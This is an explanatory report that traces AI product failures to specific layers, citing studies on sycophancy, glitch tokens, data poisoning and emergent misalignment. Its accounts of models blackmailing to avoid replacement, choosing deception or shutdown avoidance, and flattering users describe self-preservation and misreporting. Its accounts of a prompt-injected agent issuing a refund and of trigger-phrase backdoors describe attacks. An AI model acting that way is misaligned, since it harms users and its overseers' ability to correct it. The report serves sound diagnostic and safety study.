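# Where misbehavior originates in a deployed AI product, layer by layer

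## How an AI product turns a message into an answer

A chatbot or AI agent is a language model surrounded by a lot of ordinary software and text. The language model predicts text, one fragment after another. The rest of the product supplies standing instructions, looks up information, chooses settings and screens the output. In an agent, the software also carries out actions, such as sending an email or paying a refund.

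When such a product gives a false or harmful answer, the cause may be the model or another part of the product, though people tend to blame the model. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to flatter its users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the change to how the company had trained a new version of its model. A year later programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes to the product around the model.

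To find where misbehavior originates, this report treats the product as a stack of layers. A layer is a part of the product that can be changed separately and can alter what the user receives. The eight layers are pretraining, post-training, the system prompt, retrieved text, tool outputs, inference code, the wrapper and the output filter. The vendor, the company that runs the product, can inspect these layers. An outside investigator can use the product but cannot see the vendor's internal records.

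### Before the message: two rounds of training

Take a shop that sells headphones and runs an assistant with web search. Last month the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14. A customer who bought headphones three weeks ago asks whether she can still return them, and the right answer is no.

Much of what shapes the reply happened long before she typed anything. In pretraining, a program runs through a huge collection of text and compares the model's prediction of each next fragment with the fragment that actually follows. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of "to be or not to": if the model confidently predicts "the", the program adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, to make "be" more likely. The result is a file of weights. Only the model's developer can redo the process, which takes weeks or months. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on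 an openly documented model, puts pretraining at about 47 days for a version with 32 billion weights and the cost of the whole training effort at $2.75 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

A pretrained model can continue text but is poor at answering questions or refusing requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI says it first trains the model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3, and OpenAI shipped five major post-training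 updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A shop that rents its model from a developer can't change either stage and can only switch to another model.

### From the keystroke to the screen

The customer's message goes first to the wrapper, the product code around the model. The wrapper uses the message and the earlier conversation to build the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. It also picks the model and the settings. In Claude Code, for instance, one setting controls how much effort the model should spend on reasoning. Anthropic lowered the default on March 4, 2026 and restored it on April 7, after users complained. The vendor's engineers can change a wrapper with any software release.

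The wrapper places the system prompt before the customer's message. This prompt contains the vendor's standing instructions, such as to be brief and to search the shop's site for questions about policy. Because it is only text, the vendor can change it in minutes, while replacing the model's weights can take longer. During the flattery episode, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took around 24 hours.

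The model works on numbers, so software splits the context into tokens and gives each one its number from a fixed list. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It is about 3.5 English characters long for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, and about four for OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Capital letters and spaces can change the token, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can all be different tokens.

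The inference code, meaning the software and hardware that run the model's weights, then chooses each token. For a given context, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 200,000 tokens in an example from Together AI, a company that hosts models. The inference code draws one token using these probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

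Suppose the reply so far is "You can return items within", and the model gives "14" a probability of 0.8 and "30" a probability of 0.2. Plain sampling tells one customer in five the wrong period. The temperature setting, T, changes those odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. The chance of "30" falls to about 0.06 at T = 0.5 and rises to a third at T = 2, without any change to the weights. Even at temperature zero, when the most likely token should always be chosen, Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs. Whoever operates the servers controls this layer, and that may be neither the shop nor the developer. A bad software update here can degrade the output even when the weights are sound. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this happened to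 Claude in 2025.

Given the headphones question, the model should first request a search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, the model writes a query, Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results, and the cycle can repeat before the model answers with citations. The query may differ from what the user typed. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, and according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it may use saved facts about the user. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan ones.

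The pages a search returns are the retrieved text, and more people can change this layer than any other. The shop can edit its policy page, a search company can rank results differently, and a stranger can publish a new page, all without a new release from the vendor. OpenAI warns that results can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

Tool outputs are what other programs return when the model calls them, such as the purchase date from the shop's order database. Search is also a tool, but this report counts the pages it fetches as retrieved text and anything else it returns, such as an error message, as tool output. Whoever runs the tool can change what it returns, and the data behind it may change by the minute. Failures are easy to miss. When a search hits a rate limit, Anthropic's API (the interface through which other software uses the model) still returns the code for success and puts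 the error inside the response. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list and no error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a hypothetical support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when rate limits block the lookup. The customer would notice only that the advice had become worse.

The last step is the output filter, a separate check that passes, blocks, replaces or cuts off the model's text. If the filter is a list of forbidden phrases, the vendor can edit it in minutes, but a filter that is itself a trained model takes longer to change.

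The whole path fits on one line:

y = F(D(p_θ, W(s, u, r, t)))

In the equation, the wrapper W combines the system prompt s, the user's text u, the retrieved text r and the tool outputs t into one context. Given that context, the model p_θ, with weights θ, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The inference code D runs the model and samples the tokens, and the filter F turns the result into y, the text on the customer's screen. When there is a search, the request passes through W and D at least twice, and r and t are empty the first time. Each symbol on the right side of the equation belongs to one layer, except u, which belongs to the user, and θ, which belongs to two layers.

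### What it means for a failure to originate in a layer

An investigator can test whether one term in the formula causes a bad output by replacing that term, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the output goes away. Anthropic's engineers did this with Claude Code's system prompt, removing lines to measure the effect of each. They found that an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" was harmful, with a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company withdrew it on April 20, four days after shipping it. Weeks of earlier testing on a narrower set of evaluations had found nothing wrong, so the result of a replacement test depends on which evaluations are used. Because sampling varies, a single rerun also proves little, and the test needs to compare how often the bad output appears before and after the replacement.

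Holding the other layers fixed can be hard. CSET reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to criticize China's ruling party, but that the refusals disappeared when people ran the downloaded weights themselves. CSET concludes that a layer filtering or rewriting responses caused the refusals. But running the weights independently replaces the system prompt, the wrapper, the inference code and the filter all at once. If the observation holds, it suggests that the cause was outside the weights, but it doesn't show that the cause was the filter.

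A swap can also fix the answer without replacing the part that caused the error. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies the test to the steps of an agent's run, and counts a step as responsible if replacing it in at least one way and rerunning everything after it turns failure into success. That rule is sensible for repairing the run, but it seems too loose for finding where the failure began, since a late step can often undo an early mistake. For example, a filter that changed every "30 days" to "14 days" would correct the headphones answer wherever the 30 came from.

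So it matters what role the layer played:

- It *introduces* the fault if what went in was sound and what came out was not.
- It *makes the fault possible* if it adds nothing wrong of its own, but a different design would have kept the fault from reaching the user.
- It *fails to stop* the fault if catching it was its job.

A failure originates in the layer that introduces it. Replacing a layer with a version that does its own job properly, without compensating for faults in other layers, shows whether that layer introduced the failure.

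*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) works through a refund case in which the harmful action and the decision behind it happen at different steps. A support agent receives a message with an embedded instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The harm occurs when the refund is issued, one step after the decision. Shah's software locates the decision by rerunning the agent many times from each step and comparing how often the bad outcome recurs. It can also replace a tool's result, edit the context or switch the model partway through. Rerunning from an early step also resamples every later step, so early steps can appear responsible when they are not. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome. Tests on small artificial cases with known answers show that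 the logic is sound, but not how well the method would work on a live product. Having language models identify the responsible step by reading the transcript works poorly, and the best accuracy Shah cites for this approach is about 14%.

Finding the step where something went wrong doesn't identify the layer responsible. In Shah's case, the attacker introduced the fault through u. The wrapper made it possible by letting the agent pay refunds on its own, and post-training failed to stop it, though it should have taught the model to ignore instructions like the attacker's.

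In the headphones example, the customer reads, "Yes, you have 30 days to return them." At least four layers could have introduced the error in this answer, even though no one attacked the product.

| Layer | What happened | Replacement that removes the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | No search ran, and the model gave the return period most common in its training text | A model with different pretraining, same context |
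| System prompt | The instructions still include last month's 30-day rule | The same prompt with the rule corrected |
| Retrieved text | The search returned an old copy of the policy page | The current page |
| Wrapper | The search returned the current page and an old one, and the wrapper cut the current one to save space | The same wrapper without the cut |

An unlucky random draw by the inference code would be a fifth cause. Each cause produces the same sentence on the screen, and a filter that compared answers with the current policy would have caught it every time. The pretraining row is the least clear-cut because the 30 came from the weights, but no model could have learned last month's policy from older text, so the practical fix is to make the search compulsory. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes engineers who similarly look in the wrong place, blaming an unreliable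 model when the instructions conflict, or bad reasoning when a tool is broken. Some failures also happen only when two layers go wrong together, so no single row fully explains them.

### Other ways to divide the same ground

Published taxonomies use different categories. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) separates the base model from the "harness" of software, prompts and tools around it, and uses a seven-layer scheme for the harness's duties. CSET lists five components: data, training goal, architecture, surrounding system and context. Vinay groups fifteen failure modes by whether the trouble arises before the model generates text, inside the model or afterwards. Ezell and colleagues separate system factors, such as training data, from contextual ones, such as web pages, and add "cognitive errors", such as overlooking a crucial input. They concede that the distinction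 between system and context can be unclear.

The test requires a layer to be something that a particular person can replace. Some of these categories are kinds of mistake, which nobody can replace. "Factual inaccuracy", for example, fits all four rows of the table equally well.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) has the taxonomy closest to a division by parts. It sorts 385 faults from 40 agent projects into 34 types under four architectural headings, and reports that faults in one component repeatedly surfaced in another. The faults came from developers' bug reports and fixes, which are full of crashes, parsing errors and failed installations, and only 24 of them showed up as odd behavior by the agent. The study is therefore a better guide to how agent software breaks than to how often each layer misleads a user.

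Replaceability is also why one file of weights counts as two layers. Pretraining and post-training both set those weights, but a developer can redo post-training without redoing pretraining. After the first release of *Olmo 3*, its developers continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days, with no new pretraining, and published the result as Olmo 3.1. Where a developer publishes the pretrained model alongside the finished assistant, outsiders can compare the two, and a fault already present in the pretrained model probably did not start in post-training. Pretraining can't be replaced separately in the same way, because post-training adjusts one particular set of pretrained weights. Anyone who changes the pretraining has to run the post-training again, and will get different adjustments.

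## Pretrained weights and the tokenizer

Pretraining only teaches a model to predict text, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one. For the same reason, the model can give a common rule, like the 30 days in the headphones example, instead of a particular shop's own. It picks up stereotypes the same way, because words that often appear together in the training text become likely to appear together in the output. When a passage recurs many times, the model may store it and later reproduce it word for word.

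Much of what a model learns in pretraining is loose association rather than stored sentences. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched for the training passages that most influenced a model to state particular facts. Many of these passages didn't contain the fact, but made common names more likely, or a certain kind of answer more likely after a certain kind of question. Guessing from such associations works well on average but fails in unusual cases.

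Models also learn to represent characters, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires some representation of the people in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that an AI assistant is one such character, which post-training selects and refines, and that traces of other characters appear in its output. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Claude Opus 4's reasoning began with a planted line about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeovers. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. That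 seems right, but the evidence that the goal came from pretraining is its resemblance to such writing, not an experiment that changed the pretraining text.

### Tokens the model hardly saw

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, belongs to the same layer because a developer fixes its list of tokens before pretraining starts. The usual method begins with single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together in a sample of text. Each token has its own weights, and the model learns what the token means from the contexts where it appears in training. If a string was common in the sample but almost absent from the training text, it has a token that the model has learned almost nothing about.

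Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens by accident. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it turned " TheNitromeFan" into "182". An older GPT-3 model answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." They then tested all 50,257 tokens on the list with similar requests and found 374 that caused trouble. About 133 were truly strange, and the others were mostly fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". Many of the strange strings seemed to come from Reddit threads, game logs and the back ends of online shops. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the sample used to build the token list included this material and the more carefully chosen training text didn't. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, also blamed the separation between building a tokenizer and training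 a model, and they found undertrained tokens in many models by inspecting the weights and prompting.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite user reports that the problem still occurs in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every token in ten open models and found that 12% to 20% of each model's tokens failed. Their definition of failure is broad, covering any token the model can't repeat, spell or count the characters of. Between 15% and 29% of the failures involved only counting.

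Their repair is also a replacement test, because it leaves the weights and the user's text unchanged and swaps only the faulty token for other tokens that spell the same string. On average, this fixed 85% of the failing tokens. A model asked about "fortawesome" described a fort-building game, but when the word was split with a space, it correctly described an icon library. If the swap works, the fault is in how the model handles that token. This doesn't prove that the token was undertrained, because shorter pieces may also make the letters easier to count.

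### Which stage a fault follows

When a fault doesn't depend on a single token, researchers have to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this by swapping instruction datasets between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on its usual dataset and on the other's, with three random seeds for each pairing, and measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model to choose an allocation level, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. They used the difference between the answers to calculate a score from −1 to 1.

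Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared an instruction dataset. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no grouping, sorting by base scored 0.104, sorting by instruction data 0.028 and random sorting 0.014. The base therefore predicts the biases better than the dataset does, but not strongly. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the pretraining text. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. Those two models are much closer in design, which makes the replication more convincing.

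The pretrained models showed little bias. On one test of whether a believable conclusion sways the model's judgment of an argument, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After each model's usual instruction training, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50, and most of the swapped models were biased in the same direction as the normally trained model with the same base. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of the bias, and post-training brought it out. So a fault can come partly from pretraining even if the base model doesn't show it.

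Experiments that change the pretraining text give cleaner evidence. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each consisting of the start of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens, yet they needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest models. The attack's success therefore depended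 on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text.

Gibberish is an easy behavior to implant, though, and these models had no post-training. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Pretraining text can affect a model's behavior even if nobody planted it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in their training text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the harmful one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They had added training documents about AI systems in situations similar to some of the scenarios, but had written none for the rest.

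| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, scenarios with matching documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better test, because the models couldn't have learned those answers directly. In that column, adding documents about misbehaving AI made no difference, while removing ordinary text about AI cut harmful choices by almost half. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary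 one. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be chance.

Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for a failure in 2025 tests, in which Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful technical account. It considers three possible causes: post-training had accidentally encouraged the behavior, the behavior had carried over from some other part of training, or safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on what it learned in pretraining.

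Kutasov and colleagues favor the explanation that safety training left a gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the test put the model in charge of an email account. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training of a base model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. On this account, pretraining introduced the fault and post-training failed to stop it. But good stories could help even if bad stories weren't the cause, and Kutasov and colleagues didn't remove the bad ones to check. Tice and colleagues came closer to doing so with their filtered model, which still made harmful choices.

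Habits from pretraining seem to last mainly when post-training doesn't target them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping charter, then on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it. Those 164 examples addressed the exact choice being tested, whereas the instruction data in the dataset swap wasn't aimed at the biases.

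### Tracing an output to its training text

When a developer publishes the training data, anyone can search it for the source of a suspicious sentence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models, searching 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. For each starting point in an answer, the tool finds where the rest of the answer would fall in that order and gets the longest exact match from the neighboring entries. It discards matches that sit inside longer ones, keeps those made of the least common words and shows up to ten documents for each. The index also covers post-training data, so a match can suggest which stage of training a sentence came from. For example, one calculation in OLMo's solution to a competition problem appeared word for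 word in the post-training set.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match between an answer and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may appear in many documents that had no influence, and an influential document may share no long phrase with the answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code breaks up the matches, so the true source of a longer snippet no longer ranks first.

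Chang and colleagues tried to measure causes more directly, with a score for each training document d and answer a:

influence(d, a) = g(d) · g(a)

Here g is the direction in which a training step on that text would move the weights, with some corrections applied and the length rescaled to 1. A score near 1 means that training on the document moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the answer. To check the scores, the researchers trained a finished model with 8 billion weights for one more step on a high-scoring passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. These passages raised the probability more than passages from a keyword search did, but the keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. The gap between the two narrowed as models and training sets grew.

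One extra step at the end only approximates the real replacement test, which would repeat pretraining without the document and take far more computing. Each model in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, and commercial models are far larger.

Outsiders can't use either method on a closed model, because matching requires the full training text and influence scores also require the weights. An investigator can search the web for a suspicious phrase, but a hit shows only that the phrase is online now. The page may never have been in the training data, or someone may have copied the phrase from the model's output.

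### How these faults look from outside

A fault in the weights affects every product that uses them, so it should persist when an investigator rewrites the system prompt, uses the same model through another host or tries a different product built on it. A false claim that came from live search should disappear when search is turned off. Planted triggers are the hardest faults to detect because the model looks normal until someone types the right phrase.

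Sibling models often share a fault because they learned from much of the same text or use the same tokenizer. After OpenAI apparently patched ChatGPT in February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins could still get strange answers from its older sibling models, so a clean result in one product doesn't show that the underlying model and tokenizer are free of the fault. Siblings can still differ in how often they fail. Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions use the same list of 128,256 tokens, but Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 failures in the smaller and 15,878 in the larger.

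Unrelated models can share faults too. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates between 79% and 96% for models from five developers in the same test. The models may have learned from similar web text, or their developers may have left similar gaps in safety training.

Undertrained tokens are the easiest of these faults to recognize, because one exact string fails in every conversation and often works again if a space is inserted in it. For most other faults, persistence suggests that the cause is in the weights but doesn't show which training stage introduced it. A habit learned from rewards during post-training is stored in the same weights, so it also persists across prompts, hosts and products.

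Comparing the base model with the assistant helps, but it may not settle which stage a fault came from, as the biases that appeared only after instruction training show. Pretraining and later training also interact. In the synthetic experiments of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers trained a fault into one narrow area, and on harder tasks its spread to other areas depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. An outsider with only the finished assistant can't separate the effects of the two stages, because that requires retraining the base model on different data, as Kutasov and colleagues did at Anthropic.

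## Post-training

Post-training usually has two steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, applies the pretraining method to prompts paired with good answers. Training normally scores the model only on how well it predicts the answer, not the prompt, so the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. If the example answers share a verbal habit or a bug, the model learns that too.

The second step, reinforcement learning, needs no example answers, only reward signals to score the model's own. For a coding task, the score may come from running tests. For qualities that no program can check, developers train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, a standard formula puts the chance that a person prefers the first at

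1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the probabilities they imply fit the choices people made. If raters pick the answer with a joke 55% of the time, other things being equal, the reward model learns to score answers with jokes about 0.2 higher.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

A gap of 0.2 sounds harmless, but reinforcement learning can turn it into a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the usual training goal, which is to earn as much reward as possible while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution gives each answer y a new probability:

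p_new(y) = p_old(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward, β is how strongly training favors higher-reward answers, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If 1% of a model's answers contain a joke, and those answers score 0.2 higher but are otherwise the same, training multiplies the odds of a joke by e^(0.2β). With the same mild preference from raters, the share of answers with jokes rises to 2.7% at β = 5, 17% at β = 15, and 60% at β = 25.

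The shift also depends on the starting model. For a behavior that an answer either has or lacks, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model shows the behavior. Training can't reward something the model never does, and it has little effect on a model that almost always gives the same kind of answer. A reward that favors honest corrections on average can still produce more flattery if a few flattering answers score extremely well, because the highest-scoring answers count for more as β grows. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favor of agreeing with the user were common.

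A product can get a similar effect without further training by sampling several answers and showing the one with the highest reward. This leaves the answering model's weights unchanged, and the fault is in the product's selection step.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so making a word more likely in one kind of conversation can make it more likely in others. Developers have to measure how far this effect spreads.

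### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit in unusual detail. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked the company to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

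A gradual change in what users talk about is a poor explanation for a jump at a launch. The jump doesn't show which layer caused it, because a launch can bring a new system prompt and new product code along with new weights. If the word was rare before the launch, it was still rare afterwards, and OpenAI didn't find the numbers alarming.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet trend. The uneven spread is evidence against pretraining text as the main cause, and against retrieved pages too.

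The system prompt would also explain this pattern very well. Choosing Nerdy added instructions calling for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor, and OpenAI accepts that they explain part of the quirkiness. To find out whether training also contributed, the company compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Without the same-task comparison, the result might only have reflected fantasy stories having both more goblins and better scores. The percentage doesn't measure the size of the preference, but even a small preference can be enough for training to reinforce the habit.

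This explained why the habit was strong under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions occurred without that prompt. So OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training, in samples with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. A system prompt can't affect a sample that doesn't contain it, so the weights must have changed. The absolute rates could still differ a lot. For example, if mentions tripled from 2% to 6% with the prompt, they might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% without it.

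Supervised fine-tuning then seems to have passed the habit on to GPT-5.5. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as example answers, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the suspect reward, so the evidence against that reward is strong but circumstantial. The company did run something close to a replacement test on the prompt when it retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped, because the prompt had been bringing out a habit that post-training introduced.

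OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried the model in Codex, the company's coding agent, noticed the goblins immediately. Repairing the weights would have meant more training, so OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions that bans mentioning goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Willison, 2026).

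Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the ban in files that OpenAI had published with Codex's open-source code. Such a specific ban suggests to outsiders that the model has the habit, since vendors have little reason to forbid something their model doesn't do. The ban doesn't change the model's weights, so the habit can return in any product that omits that instruction. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can compare Codex's behavior with and without it.

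### Flattery in GPT-4o

The flattery that appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025 also came from rewards, but the likely fault was in the balance between several of them. OpenAI had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem more simply to too much focus on short-term feedback.

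This can happen even when no single reward is wrong. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, and user feedback scores it 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training begins to favor it.

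The tests before launch missed the change partly because user ratings measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged. OpenAI tried the new model on a small share of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers, and how they used the product. Users seemed to like the model, but their ratings were a poor way to detect that it was seeking approval too much. The standard evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

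The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the prompt first because that was quick, then restored the earlier weights slowly to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Willison (2025) describes the prompt change as a temporary fix, which seems right.

Users got more balanced answers after the rollback, which is good evidence that the update introduced the flattery. But the rollback removed every part of the update at once, so we can't tell from it which reward was responsible. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, which would mean the context contributed too.

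### When narrow training has broad effects

Goblins and flattery were fairly close to what the rewards favored. In other cases, training on one narrow task has changed seemingly unrelated behavior.

In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though nothing of the kind appeared in its training examples. They called this effect emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't show it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%, which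 is the fairer estimate.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn only the narrow behavior, such as writing bad code, if training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. But general misalignment fits the training examples better and is less affected by small disturbances to the model, so ordinary training tends to produce it instead.

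Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 unfinished sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship", while the insecure version described tracking the person down with a gun. The effect replicated in GPT-4o, whose insecure version showed 13.4 percentage points more misalignment than the secure version on these sentences and 23.1 points more on a test of deception. Among 12 open models, only two showed the effect in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one run.

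The effect also appeared late in training. One DeepSeek run had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other prompts got significantly worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. However, they chose the stopping points by measuring misalignment, so a developer who doesn't measure it won't know when to stop.

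Later work has mostly supported the basic effect but made its size harder to state. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested. The two open models among them had 235 and 397 billion weights, which fits the pattern with model size. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model on risky financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against more bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) warns that any single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the questions,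 and that a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviors.

### Learning to cheat

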